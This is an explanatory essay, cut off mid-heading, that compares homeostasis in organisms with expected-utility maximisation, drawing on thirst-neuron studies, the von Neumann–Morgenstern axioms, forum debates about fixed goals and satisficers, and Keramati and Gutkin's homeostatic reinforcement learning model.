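# Homeostasis and proxy goals compared with utility maximisation in living organisms

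## The claim that organisms keep themselves in balance instead of maximising utility

Homeostasis, a central idea in physiology, is the process of keeping bodily variables such as water, salt, energy and temperature within the limits an organism needs to stay alive and healthy. Economists and decision theorists start instead with an agent that acts to maximise a single quantity, which they call utility. Some writers hold that living things maintain homeostasis and do not maximise utility. Others reply that keeping a body in balance is itself a way of maximising something. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because organisms often respond to signals that stand in for the state of the body rather than to the state itself.

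Thirst is a clear example. In *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016) kept mice from water overnight and recorded neurons that drive drinking. These neurons are in the subfornical organ, a small brain region that also senses the composition of the blood. Once the mice had water, the neurons' activity began to drop at the first lick and was well down within a minute. The mice stopped drinking when this activity reached its resting level. Five minutes after the water arrived, the concentration of the blood still had not changed, because swallowed water takes tens of minutes to reach it. The mice therefore stopped drinking based on a forecast, and such forecasts can be accurate. Ryan (2018) notes in *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* that dogs, camels and sheep make up a water deficit accurately as soon as they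 can drink, although rats, horses and humans may take several hours.

The mouse's drinking involves a signal, its bodily balance and its fitness. The mouse acts on the signal, the passage of water through its mouth, which predicts that its blood will be diluted. Natural selection favours keeping the blood in balance because a mouse that dries out leaves no more young. Balance therefore contributes to fitness, which is the expected contribution of offspring to later generations, adjusted for their quality. Each of the three normally serves the next, but an animal can get one without the next. When Zimmerman and colleagues gave salt-loaded mice strong salt water, which could not restore the balance of their blood, the thirst neurons at first quietened just as they did for fresh water. Their activity climbed back only after about a minute.

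A sensory proxy is a signal, such as taste, that an organism acts on instead of the bodily change it predicts. A goal proxy is something an organism pursues for its own sake, such as food, because pursuing it tended to raise its ancestors' fitness. For a thirsty mouse, wetness in the mouth is a sensory proxy for the dilution of its blood, and water is a goal proxy for offspring.

### From the internal environment to the thermostat

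Textbooks usually explain homeostasis with a thermostat. In *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, the philosophers Bechtel and Bich (2024) argue that this picture comes from the cyberneticists, the mid-twentieth-century theorists of control in machines and animals, rather than from the physiologists who founded the subject. They think the cyberneticists narrowed the idea.

The French physiologist Claude Bernard described the idea of homeostasis before the word existed. From the 1850s he argued that the tissues of a higher animal live in an internal environment of circulating fluids, which shields them from the outside world. In a book of 1878 he sorted living things by how steady they keep this environment. Seeds lead a latent life. Plants, invertebrates and cold-blooded vertebrates lead an "oscillating" life, which varies with their surroundings. Birds and mammals lead a "free and independent"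 life, because they hold their water, heat, oxygen and energy reserves nearly constant even when their surroundings change.

Walter Cannon, an American physiologist, coined the word homeostasis in 1926 and described the idea at length in 1929. He took the first half of the word from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because he meant a state that allows some variation, so he described ranges. Human body temperature normally moves between 36.3 and 37.3°C over a day, and is dangerous if it stays at 42 to 43°C. Blood glucose normally lies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. Cannon called the range from 70 down to 45 a margin of safety, with serious symptoms at its lower end, and above 180 sugar spills into the kidneys. Such a band of values is called a defended range. In Cannon's account, surplus glucose seeps into loose connective tissue, or turns into glycogen in the liver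 and muscles, and returns to the blood when the level drops, without anything having to compare the blood with a target.

The cyberneticists brought in a more exact picture from engineering. In negative feedback, a controller detects that the output of a process has departed from a target and acts to bring it back. The target is the set point; in a body, it is the value of a variable toward which regulation returns it. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, and in 1948 Wiener introduced the name cybernetics. Part of the attraction was that feedback is easy to write as mathematics. For body temperature, the physiologist Harold Hammel proposed in 1965:

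R − R₀ = α(T − T_set)

Here R is the regulated metabolic rate, R₀ the basal rate, T the measured temperature, T_set the set point, and α a constant that sets the strength of the response. For heat production α is negative, so metabolism rises when the temperature falls below the set point. The extra heat warms the body, and the response shrinks again. Many physiologists came to equate homeostasis with this kind of loop.

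Some critics then observed that the set point moves. A feverish mammal shivers to hold a higher temperature, and a hibernating one still regulates its temperature, but at a lower level. Nicholas Mrosovsky named such shifts rheostasis in 1990. Other critics observed that many adjustments come before any disturbance. Martin Moore-Ede, who studied daily rhythms, pointed out in 1986 that a response that depends on making new proteins would come too late if it waited for the disturbance. In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer proposed replacing homeostasis with allostasis, or "stability through change", which is regulation that acts on predicted needs, or shifts the set point, before a deviation occurs. The mouse that stops drinking early is an example, and its prediction may depend partly on experience. *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation* (Liu, Namkung and colleagues,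 2026) describes rapid thirst quenching as a learned prediction.

A more radical group doubted that set points exist as parts of a body. Andrej Romanovsky argued that the brain area Hammel expected to compare actual with target temperature makes no such comparison. In his account, body temperature settles where many independent loops balance. Thirst may be a partial exception. In *A gut-to-brain signal of fluid osmolarity controls thirst satiation*, Zimmerman, Huey and colleagues (2019) found single neurons in mice that combine signals from the mouth, the gut and the blood, and they remark that researchers have rarely, if ever, observed such integration directly in a living animal. Their finding identifies one place where the brain estimates need, but doesn't explain why the estimate settles at one value rather than another.

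Bechtel and Bich reply that all these critics are attacking the cyberneticists' version of homeostasis. In Bechtel and Bich's reading, Bernard and Cannon thought the purpose of regulation was to maintain the conditions in which an organism can carry on the activities that keep it alive, and they accepted any means of doing so. This reading fits Cannon's ranges well. It is more speculative about prediction and moving targets, because neither man discussed animals that maintain different conditions at different times. The suggestion that both would have welcomed the later work is conjecture.

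The broad reading matters for the comparison with utility because it supplies a standard for judging set points themselves. Bechtel and Bich say that a rise in body temperature of one or two degrees during an infection serves the organism, while a rise of four or five does not. If they are right, set points are means to a further end, and one can ask whether that end is a single quantity.

### What maximising expected utility requires

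A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose a thirsty animal gets a utility of 10 from a full pool, 0 from a dry one, and 6 from a reliable trickle. If the pool is full half the time and dry otherwise, going to the pool has an expected utility of 5, so an animal that maximises expected utility goes to the trickle.

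Neither animals nor people come with such numbers. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that the numbers exist exactly when an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms. A gamble here is any set of outcomes with their probabilities, including a single certain outcome.

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. It never simply lacks a ranking.
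- Transitivity: an agent that likes water at least as much as food, and food at least as much as salt, likes water at least as much as salt.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers water to food and food to nothing, then at some probability a gamble between water and nothing is exactly as good to it as food for certain.
- Independence: an agent that prefers water to food also prefers a coin toss between water and some third thing to a coin toss between food and that same third thing, whatever the third thing is.

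If an agent satisfies all four axioms, there is a utility function for which it always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Conversely, any agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms, so an agent that genuinely violates any one of them cannot be described as maximising expected utility.

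An animal with several separate needs would violate the completeness axiom if it had no way of ranking them against each other. It would violate continuity if it put air before food so absolutely that no quantity of food could offset the slightest added risk of suffocation. Having many needs does not in itself violate the axioms.

The theorem also describes only the pattern of an agent's preferences, not what goes on inside the agent. An agent can show this pattern without ever calculating a utility. As-if maximisation is behaviour that fits maximising some function, whether or not anything in the organism computes that function.

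### The forum debate over fixed goals

An online debate that began with artificial intelligence and turned to people offers a compact version of the dispute about homeostasis. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, posted on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questioned the common assumption that an advanced AI system would have a fixed final goal surrounding all of its abilities like a wrapper. The wrapper determines which ability the system uses and when, and nothing inside it can alter the goal. Nostalgebraist pointed out that humans are capable even though their goals change.

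A defender of the picture replied that the example to look at is keeping the body in working order, not changing values, because it is a more central human goal and the wrapper fits it better. People eat when they are hungry, crave salt when they lack it, find shelter from the cold and pull their hands off hot stoves, and hardly anyone can talk them out of it. The defender also argued that some overall goal seems necessary to settle which sub-goal to pursue at a given moment and how much of one to give up for another.

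The defender admitted that homeostasis and utility maximisation do not match exactly, for two reasons. The first is that people optimise proxies for homeostasis, not homeostasis itself. But these proxies may be how the expectation of utility is implemented. No animal can observe its own future condition, so it needs an estimate, and hunger or a wet mouth would serve as one. The second reason is that homeostasis is itself a proxy for the reproduction and help to kin that selection favoured. The defender conceded that classical expected utility theory has no natural place for this, because it takes an agent's utility as given and does not explain what the utility is for.

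The claim that signals such as thirst are estimates of utility needs a restriction, because almost any signal that goes along with survival could pass for one, and the claim would then exclude nothing. It becomes testable if the signal has to behave like an estimate, by varying with the amount at stake and changing when it turns out wrong. Thirst meets these conditions fairly well. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, thirst neurons became less active in proportion to the water drunk, even when the body absorbed none of it, and the lasting part of the effect faded as drinking without absorption was repeated. This is good evidence that the signal is an estimate of future water balance, but an estimate of utility would also have to weigh water against food, warmth and safety.

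Other participants questioned the idea of homeostasis itself. One objected that the word means staying the same, and that single people often do not want to stay single. The defender answered that it means staying within the range in which one is healthily alive, as it does in physiology. That definition does not explain courtship, college or going to the gym, and the defender agreed that homeostasis does not account for everything people do. Another participant pointed to people who starve themselves to death or accept martyrdom for reasons they find compelling, which suggests that care of the body is one motive among others. The defender then retreated to the claim that homeostasis resists disturbance better than most pursuits do. This is a large concession, because the wrapper was supposed to stand above every other motive, not to be one motive that usually prevails.

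In the same discussion, nostalgebraist set out the opposing view that human conduct is not driven by any single top-level preference. People can reason as decision theory prescribes, but this is one skill among many, and they use it only some of the time. They seek power less than a capable maximiser would, and when they do seek it, they often want it for its own sake. Their goals also change in ways they accept or even welcome. Some people come to care about animals, lose a faith that had given them their whole purpose, or develop a consuming passion for higher mathematics, a subject they had once never heard of. Some have children partly because they expect parenthood to change what they value.

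Nostalgebraist acknowledged that several of these cases can be interpreted differently. A person who loses a faith or discovers mathematics may have the same preferences as before but different beliefs about the world. Parenthood could be a special case because it is so closely tied to natural selection. The argument therefore depends on how many such changes there are and how varied they are. It also concerns values over a lifetime, whereas the defender's best examples concern hunger and cold over hours, so both sides could be right about the behaviour they had in mind.

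In a separate thread on the forum, *faul_sname's Shortform*, one reply challenges the contrast between balance and maximising more sharply. It argues that an agent which restores its balance is a maximiser "under a paper-thin disguise" if it also acts to make future disturbances less likely or to stay in balance for longer, and is probably not a powerful agent if it does not. The challenge is relevant to animals because they act ahead of need, as allostasis describes. However, the two options leave out much of biology. A mouse that drinks with its meal, before the food has concentrated its blood, prevents a disturbance in the next hour, but this does not show that it is maximising the time it will spend in balance over its life.

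### Three separate questions

Much of this disagreement persists because the sentence "organisms maximise utility" can mean three things.

One claim is that behaviour fits some utility function. It concerns only choices, and choices that violate any of the four axioms would count against it. Observers can test it without examining the animal's internal workings, provided they can specify what the animal takes the outcomes to be.

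Another claim is that the organism computes a utility function, meaning that something in it represents the worth of different goods on one scale and guides its choices accordingly. This is a claim about mechanism, and a good fit to behaviour does not establish it. A soap film settles into the shape with the least area its frame allows without calculating areas. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, apply the same caution to their own framework, the free energy principle, on which organisms survive by avoiding states that are improbable for their kind. Being able to describe a system as minimising a quantity, they write, does not guarantee that the system carries out any such computation. Likewise, a model may define a drive as the distance between the bodily state and its set point, and predict behaviour well by assuming that the organism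 reduces this distance, even if no single quantity in the brain corresponds to it.

The remaining claim is that selection shaped behaviour toward one quantity, presumably fitness. This is a claim about history, and it could be true of an animal that never computes that quantity. Selection might have favoured separate reflexes that together helped the animal's ancestors leave many descendants in the places where they lived. Conversely, a brain might compare all its options on a single scale, and that scale might track fitness poorly once sugar is easy to get.

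The two sides of the forum debate sometimes answered different questions. The wrapper is a claim about mechanism, though at one point it was softened to the claim that people behave just as though they had a wrapper. When nostalgebraist denied that conduct flows from a top-level preference, that was also a claim about mechanism, but the evidence for it was behaviour over a lifetime. The evidence from the thirsty mouse is mainly about mechanism, because it shows how the mouse's brain combines several signals into a running estimate of one need. Other kinds of evidence are needed to show whether the mouse would trade water against food consistently, and whether its rule for when to stop drinking is the one that leaves the most offspring.

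## Whether keeping in balance can be written as maximising expected utility

An agent can satisfy all four axioms without wanting more of anything. Economists usually add the separate assumption that more is better, because they study money and the things money buys. Without that assumption, a utility function can rise to a peak and fall again, so an animal that stops drinking when it has had enough can still be a maximiser.

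### Satiation and a fixed target

Let x be the amount of water in an animal's body and x* its set point. A simple utility function for keeping water in balance is:

u(x) = −(x − x*)²

Utility reaches its highest value, zero, at the set point and falls ever more steeply on either side. An animal with this function drinks when it is dry, stops at the set point and refuses any further water. It satisfies the axioms because it ranks gambles by averaging fixed numbers. The average works out as:

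E[u] = −(m − x*)² − v

Here m is the mean amount of water the gamble would leave in the body, and v is the variance, which measures how widely the possible amounts spread around that mean. The animal therefore avoids risk as well as deviation. If one source will certainly leave it one unit short, and another is equally likely to leave it three units over or three units under, the expected utilities are −1 and −9. The animal takes the certain shortfall, even though the gamble would leave it with the right amount on average.

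A defended range is just as easy to represent. For Cannon's band of normal blood glucose, utility could be zero everywhere inside the band and fall as glucose moves further outside it. An animal with this utility function is indifferent between any two levels in the band, which the axioms allow.

One can write a utility function for several needs by squaring the deviation of each, adding the squares and putting a minus sign in front. The sum without the minus sign is one measure of drive. Suppose an animal is four units short of water and one unit short of food, and both needs count equally. A unit of water reduces the sum from 17 to 10, and a unit of food only from 17 to 16, so the animal drinks. After three units of water it is one unit short of each and has no preference between them. A single fixed function thus produces what an observer would see as two needs taking turns as each became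 pressing, the pattern people usually have in mind when they contrast homeostasis with maximising.

### Preferences that change with the body

An animal prefers water to food when it is thirsty and food to water when it is hungry. Its preferences seem to change, but the theorem concerns an agent whose preferences are fixed. The usual answer is to describe the outcome as the bodily state that follows the choice, rather than as "water" or "food". The table applies the squared-deviation function to the same animal on two occasions.

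| Shortfall at the start | After one unit of water | After one unit of food |
|---|---|---|
| Water 3, food 1 | Water 2, food 1: utility −5 | Water 3, food 0: utility −9 |
| Water 1, food 3 | Water 0, food 3: utility −9 | Water 1, food 2: utility −5 |

The animal chooses water on the first occasion and food on the second, but its ranking of bodily states is the same throughout.

Biologists rely on this reasoning when they judge whether an animal's choices are consistent. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, describe a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences are circular, but nobody would call her irrational, because she was in a different state each time. They write that all parties to the debate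 over rationality accept that consistency matters only while the chooser's state and the properties of the options stay constant.

This answer works for one choice at a time. Over a longer period, a claim that an animal maximises utility is incomplete unless it also specifies how far ahead the outcomes reach. Suppose an animal trades a store of food for one drink when it is full, then gives three drinks to get the same store back when it is hungry a few hours later. Each trade improved its bodily state at the time, yet it ends with the store it began with and two fewer drinks. If an outcome is the state of the body just after a choice, the animal maximised utility both times. If an outcome is the whole day, and the animal could foresee its hunger, it chose a worse day over a better one. Such losses build up slowly, because a trader has to wait for the animal to get hungry again before repeating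 the trades.

### How the description can become empty

If a theorist may split an outcome in two whenever choices do not fit utility maximisation, every set of choices will fit. Some splits are harmless. Schuck-Paim and colleagues give the example of a guest who takes a mango from a basket of many mangoes and one apple, but takes an apple when the basket holds equal numbers of both. Taking the last apple would be rude, so few people would object to treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different outcomes for this guest.

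A short construction makes this exact. Let h be everything that has happened to an organism so far and a the action it takes next. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the organism would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

A utility function can give the maximum score of 1 to whatever something does at each moment, so any behaviour can be written as maximising expected utility. This holds for a mouse that drinks when thirsty, a mouse that walks away from water and dies, and a stone. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the same point about a creature that merely twitches.

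Circular choices can be explained away in the same way. Suppose a mouse chooses water over food on Monday, food over salt on Tuesday, and salt over water on Wednesday, in the same bodily state each time. A theorist can reply that Monday's water and Wednesday's water are different options because they were offered on different days. No option then ever comes up twice, so no behaviour could reveal a violation of transitivity.

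A utility function summarises behaviour compactly only when the same outcomes turn up in many different choices. Ten possible outcomes form 45 pairs, and an observer who knew nothing else would have to record the animal's choice from each pair. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes replaces that list. If the animal also maximises expected utility when it chooses between gambles, ten utilities are enough to predict its choices among infinitely many gambles over those outcomes. But if each moment of each history counts as a separate outcome, no outcome recurs, so the utility function is as long as the record of behaviour and predicts nothing beyond it.

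AI Impacts holds that arguments from consistency still reveal a force toward goal-directed behaviour. But that force applies only to a creature that cares about what it ends up with, since otherwise it loses nothing by trading in circles. A creature that only twitches has no such concern. In organisms, selection partly makes up for this, because a lineage that spends energy going round in circles tends to leave fewer descendants. This is a reason to expect living things to behave as if they ranked outcomes, at least in choices their ancestors often faced. The reason rests on the history of the lineage and does not depend on the construction with ones and zeros.

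### Restrictions that restore content

The claim that an animal maximises utility becomes testable once the theorist restricts how outcomes are described. The most useful restriction is to define them by bodily variables that can be measured without watching the choice, such as the concentration of the blood or the amount of body fat. The animal must then treat two options alike if they lead to the same values, whatever day it is. Schuck-Paim and colleagues met this standard with starlings by changing the birds' food intake independently of the options on offer, so their explanation based on bodily state could have turned out wrong.

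Ignoring history altogether would be too strict, because a week of fever is worse than an hour of it. A common compromise is to give each state a utility per unit of time and add these up. An animal that prefers an hour in one state to an hour in another must then also prefer a day in the first to a day in the second. Some cases seem to be exceptions. For example, half a minute without air does a mammal no harm while ten minutes can kill it, so the harm is not proportional to the time. But the oxygen left in the blood and tissues falls during that time, and adding oxygen to the list of bodily variables removes the exception. This addition is legitimate because, unlike "being Monday's water", oxygen can be measured with an instrument and helps predict what happens in other cases, such as diving.

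The function also has to be simple enough to estimate from some choices and test against others. Choices between certain outcomes are a weak test because they can reveal only a ranking, and any ranking of a limited number of outcomes fits some utility function. Choices between gambles are a stricter test. Under the squared-deviation function, for example, an animal would treat a sure one-unit shortage of water as equal to a one-in-nine chance of a three-unit shortage. If it does, the function predicts its choices at other odds and shortages without further adjustment.

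### Choices that no utility function fits

Under these restrictions, some kinds of behaviour do conflict with maximising expected utility, and the clearest example is choosing in a circle. If an animal prefers water to food, food to salt, and salt to water, all in the same bodily state, then no utility function can represent its choices, because u(water) would have to be greater than u(food), u(food) greater than u(salt), and u(salt) greater than u(water).

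Ordinary descriptions of homeostasis often suggest that some needs have strict priority over others, with air before water and water before food. No utility function can represent strict priority as expected utility maximisation, because such priority violates the continuity axiom. Suppose an animal prefers breathing with a full stomach (A) to breathing with an empty stomach (B), and prefers B to suffocating (C). Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. A gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise then has an expected utility of p. If air has absolute priority, the animal prefers B to this gamble at every p below 1, even when the chance of suffocating is one in a billion, so u(B) must be at least 1. But the animal also prefers A to B, so u(B) must be less than 1, which is a contradiction.

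This argument depends on gambles if there are only a few outcomes. An animal that puts "enough air" before "enough food" has four outcomes to rank, and four numbers can rank them. If both needs vary continuously and air has absolute priority at every level, no assignment of numbers can rank the outcomes, even without gambles. Each level of air would need its own stretch of the number line to hold the different levels of food. These stretches could not overlap, and the line does not have room for a separate one for every level of air.

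Real animals probably do not have such priorities. A suffocating animal ignores food, but it would do the same if u(B) were 0.999999. With that utility, it would still accept a risk of suffocation below one in a million to get a meal. The two cases differ only in choices involving very small risks, and animals take small risks all the time. A seal that dives for fish accepts some chance of not reaching the surface, though it may only be avoiding the greater danger of starving. Courtship cannot be explained this way, because it exposes many animals to predators and does nothing for their own survival. Needs look strictly ordered because they are urgent, in the sense that the utility function is very steep.

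The remaining conflict arises if an animal cannot compare its needs. The economist Herbert Simon complained in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that "the classical theory does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples". He suggested replacing the single utility number with a list of numbers, one for each kind of pay-off. An animal would then have one score for water and another for food, with no way to convert one into the other.

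Incomparability is hard to detect, because an animal placed between food and water will eventually go to one of them even if it cannot compare them. One test is to improve one option slightly. If the animal is indifferent between a portion of food and a drink, a slightly larger portion should make it choose the food. If it cannot compare them, the larger portion may not change its behaviour, even though it prefers the larger portion to the smaller one.

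Incomparable needs are not necessarily a handicap that selection would remove. An animal with no preference between a drink and either of two portions of food could swap the larger portion for the drink, then the drink for the smaller portion, and end up with less food than it started with. *there are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no theorem shows such losses to be unavoidable for agents that do not maximise expected utility. In this example, the animal can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. It can follow this rule without comparing food with water, but it must remember what it gave up. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given species has separate needs protected by such a rule or one scale for all of them.

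### Whether a homeostatic agent is a maximiser in disguise

The opposition between balancing and maximising often rests on another idea in Simon's paper. He thought people and other organisms lack the information and computing power that the theory assumes, and he proposed a simpler scheme that gives a pay-off a value of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. Someone selling a house might treat $15,000 as the dividing line. The seller looks for an action whose possible results are all satisfactory, takes it and stops looking. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions, where it reduced about a septillion lines of play to fewer than a hundred. Later writers call an agent that stops at "good enough" a satisficer.

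Applied to a body, the scheme assigns a utility of 1 inside the defended range and 0 outside it. If some action is certain to keep the body in range, an animal that takes it and stops has maximised utility, because nothing scores higher than 1. If no action is certain to work, the expected utility of an action is the probability that it keeps the body in range, so an animal that stops at 0.99 has not maximised if it could reach 0.999. A maximising agent would never stop, because it could always store more food, dig a deeper burrow or keep watch for longer.

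In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory of value timid if there is some payoff for which no better payoff, however good, makes up for a slightly lower probability of getting it. An agent that cares only about staying in range is an extreme case, because no payoff is better for it than being in range. It can only improve its probability of staying there, which is the basis for the charge that it is a maximiser in disguise.

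The charge does not apply to an agent that only corrects present deviations, such as Hammel's temperature loop, which does not prepare for future cold. It can still apply to the many animals that do prepare for the future.

One reason an animal that looks ahead may stop making itself safer is that safety takes energy and time. Raising its probability of staying safe from 0.99 to 0.999 gains 0.009, but going on to 0.9999 gains only 0.0009. If each step uses energy or time worth 0.001 on the same scale, an animal that fully maximises expected utility takes the first step and then rests.

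The other way is to use a threshold. The animal acts when it predicts more than a 1 per cent chance of leaving the range, and treats any risk of 1 per cent or less as equally good. This animal is not maximising expected utility. Suppose one shelter keeps it in range with probability 0.985 and another with probability 0.98. Both fall short of the threshold, so it prefers the safer shelter. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether it stays in range for certain or has to use a shelter. Its overall probability of staying in range becomes 0.9925 with the safer shelter and 0.99 with the other. Both meet the threshold, so it no longer cares which shelter it would use. This violates the independence axiom, which requires it to keep its preference when the same coin toss is added to both options.

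An observer could tell the two animals apart by reducing the disutility of each step. If it fell to 0.0005, the animal that weighs disutility against benefit would go on to 0.9999, while the animal with a threshold would stay where it was. Whether a homeostatic agent is a maximiser is therefore partly a factual question about when it stops preparing. Observing only that it prepares, or that it eventually stops, does not settle the question.

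Stuart Armstrong extended this criticism in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, which concerns artificial agents able to rewrite themselves. His satisficer is satisfied once its expected utility reaches a set level. Since a maximiser of the same utility would do at least as well, becoming one is often an easy way for the satisficer to reach its target. In a reader's example, a contestant with a target of 9 paperclips gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she first makes herself a maximiser, she expects 9, which meets the target.

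Much of the discussion under Armstrong's post was about what a satisficer is, and one distinction made there matters for bodies. An agent can require that the average amount of something reach a target, or it can count each possible amount only up to the target and then take the average. Suppose an animal needs 9 units of water and has the option of a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of yielding 90 units and a 90 per cent chance of yielding nothing. The average is 9, which satisfies an agent that looks only at the average. If each amount is counted only up to 9, the gamble is worth 0.9, because the body can't use the other 81 units. Keeping in balance requires the capped version. An agent that maximises the capped average is already an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, with a ceiling on its utility, so it has nothing to gain from becoming a maximiser.

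Another reader proposed a utility of 1 within a band and 0 on either side. An agent with this function would not want to become something that piles up paperclips, since that would take it out of the band. Armstrong answered that such an agent is also a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, and that the remaining disagreement was about words. He is right about the definitions, but the shape of the function greatly affects behaviour. An observer who knew only that an animal maximises something bounded could not predict whether it would hoard or sleep.

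Armstrong's argument does not apply directly to animals, because they do not rewrite their own brains. The nearest parallel is a mutant that prepares a little more than its neighbours. Selection favours the mutant if the extra safety adds more offspring than the extra preparation takes away. It stops favouring more preparation once the time and food would be better used for breeding, so it does not push animals toward unlimited caution.

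### Several bounded goals

The strongest reason for describing organisms by many bounded goals is that each goal limits how far the animal pursues the others. Suppose an animal has ten units of effort to divide between food and water, and each unit of effort brings in one unit of either. If every unit of food adds 3 to its utility and every unit of water adds 2, without limit, the animal puts all its effort into food. Suppose instead that each need has a target of 8 units and the animal minimises 3(8 − a)² + 2(8 − b)², where a is its effort on food and b its effort on water. The best division is then 5.6 for food and 4.4 for water. Because the penalty grows with the square of the deviation, neglecting one need soon adds more to the penalty than the animal can remove by meeting the other. If it had 100 units of effort available, it would use 8 on each need and then rest.

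One good reply to this is that several bounded goals are still a single goal. In the discussion with Armstrong, a reader objected that an agent pursuing one thing to the limit could ruin its chances of getting enough of another. Armstrong answered that if the agent wants U₁ above N₁ and U₂ above N₂, it can aim to make the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂ greater than zero, which is one number with one target. The reader agreed but replied that the combined goal is harder to pursue destructively, because each added need rules out more plans, including some that would damage things the list leaves out. Both points seem correct. The number of needs does not affect whether a utility function exists, but it considerably affects what the function leads an animal to do.

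Bounded needs can also give a reason to accumulate resources without limit. A person can use only so much water in a day, but a larger reservoir makes every future day a little safer, and no amount of storage makes the future certain. The multiple needs slow the accumulation, since time spent on the reservoir is time away from food and warmth, but they don't remove the motive.

Moderation alone is poor evidence for set points. An animal whose utility is √a + √b always wants more of both goods, but it still divides ten units evenly because each further unit of a good is worth less than the last. It behaves differently from the animal with targets only when there is plenty. Given 100 units of effort, it spends 50 on each good, while the animal with targets stops at 8. Showing that an organism keeps itself in balance, and does not merely have diminishing returns, therefore requires observing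 what it does with a surplus.

### Proxies and selves that change

So far the utility function has been defined over the state of one clearly identified body. If the quantity to be maximised is survival, it can become unclear whether utility should depend on the state of a body and, if so, which body.

Suppose an animal could alter the signals it acts on, for instance by switching off its thirst. Doing so would be as good as drinking if its utility function were defined over the signal, but very harmful if the function were defined over the state of its blood. The two functions usually predict the same behaviour, because thirst normally goes away when the blood is diluted. Even the behaviour of the mice that drank strong salt water is consistent with both, because their mistaken thirst signal was presumably corrected by another signal that tracked the blood more closely. An observer can choose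 to define the function over the blood, but the animal's usual behaviour does not require that choice.

What counts as the organism surviving is no better defined than the signal. If someone could make an exact copy of an organism, defining a utility function for its survival would require deciding whether the copy counts, whether two copies are better than one, and how much of the original has to remain. These questions can't be answered from physiology, so the animal's preferences over such outcomes would be incomplete and the theorem would not apply to them.

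The usual reply is that animals' ancestors could not edit their own thirst or duplicate themselves at will, so selection did not shape drives to handle these situations sensibly. This explains the gaps and is enough for most purposes. A biologist can limit the outcomes to those that the animal's ancestors regularly met, and a utility function over that set may be complete. But the function does not cover outcomes outside that set, so the biologist cannot say that the animal maximises its survival in general.

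The reply is also only partly true. Natural selection has never acted on people who could edit their own drives, but it has often acted on organisms that multiply or overlap. A bacterium divides into two cells, and neither has a better claim to be the original. A hydra, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, grows a bud that becomes a separate animal. A pregnant mammal shares water, salt and oxygen with a fetus across the placenta. In each case, the cells or bodies keep correcting their own deviations without needing a definition of the self, and selection acts on how many descendants result. A bacterium's descendants can be counted even though there is no definite answer to whether it survived dividing. So if a single quantity does underlie the behaviour of such organisms, fitness is a better candidate than survival.

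## A learning model in which reward is the reduction of bodily need

Even with a ranking of bodily states, a young animal has to learn much about which plants are food and where to find water. To learn this, it needs some signal that one result was better than another. In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that the signal is relief. In his theory, a need is a departure of the body from its best state. Need produces drive, and an animal tends to repeat whatever it was doing when its drive fell. This theory, known as drive reduction, dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s.

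Several simple facts conflict with Hull's idea that reward is the reduction of bodily need. Animals eat, drink and shiver before they have any deficit to reduce. Money and a light that predicts food both become rewarding, although neither changes the state of the body. Food injected straight into a vein reduces need but does not work as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, tried to address these problems by combining Hull's idea with reinforcement learning.

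Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. After each action, the agent compares the reward it received with what it expected and shifts its expectation by a fraction of the difference. If it expected 5 and received 7, and the fraction is 0.4, its new expectation is 5.8. Expectations also spread backwards to whatever comes before a reward, which is how a light that regularly comes on before food can acquire value.

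The theory doesn't specify what counts as a reward. In computing, the designer decides. Keramati and Gutkin point out that the definition in psychology tends to be circular, because animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek. Their model avoids this by defining reward in terms of measurable physiological variables.

### Drive as a distance

The model describes the body as a list of regulated variables, H = (h₁, h₂, …), such as glucose, temperature and the concentration of the blood. H* is the list of their set points, and drive is the distance between H and H*:

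D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The exponent n makes large deviations count for more than small ones, and the root m compresses the total. If an action changes the body by K, the new state is H + K, and the reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

An action that raises drive has a negative reward, which acts as a punishment.

Drive is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance when m and n both equal 2, not 1 as Keramati and Gutkin write. For example, an animal that is three units short of water and four short of food has a drive of √(9 + 16) = 5 if m = n = 2. If m = n = 1, its drive is 3 + 4 = 7, the city-block distance. With n = 2 and m = 1, drive is the sum of squared deviations. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) give the correct values for straight-line distance in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the model and models derived from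 it. The slip does not affect the model's main result, which holds for any drive function.

### Why this reward keeps a body near its set point

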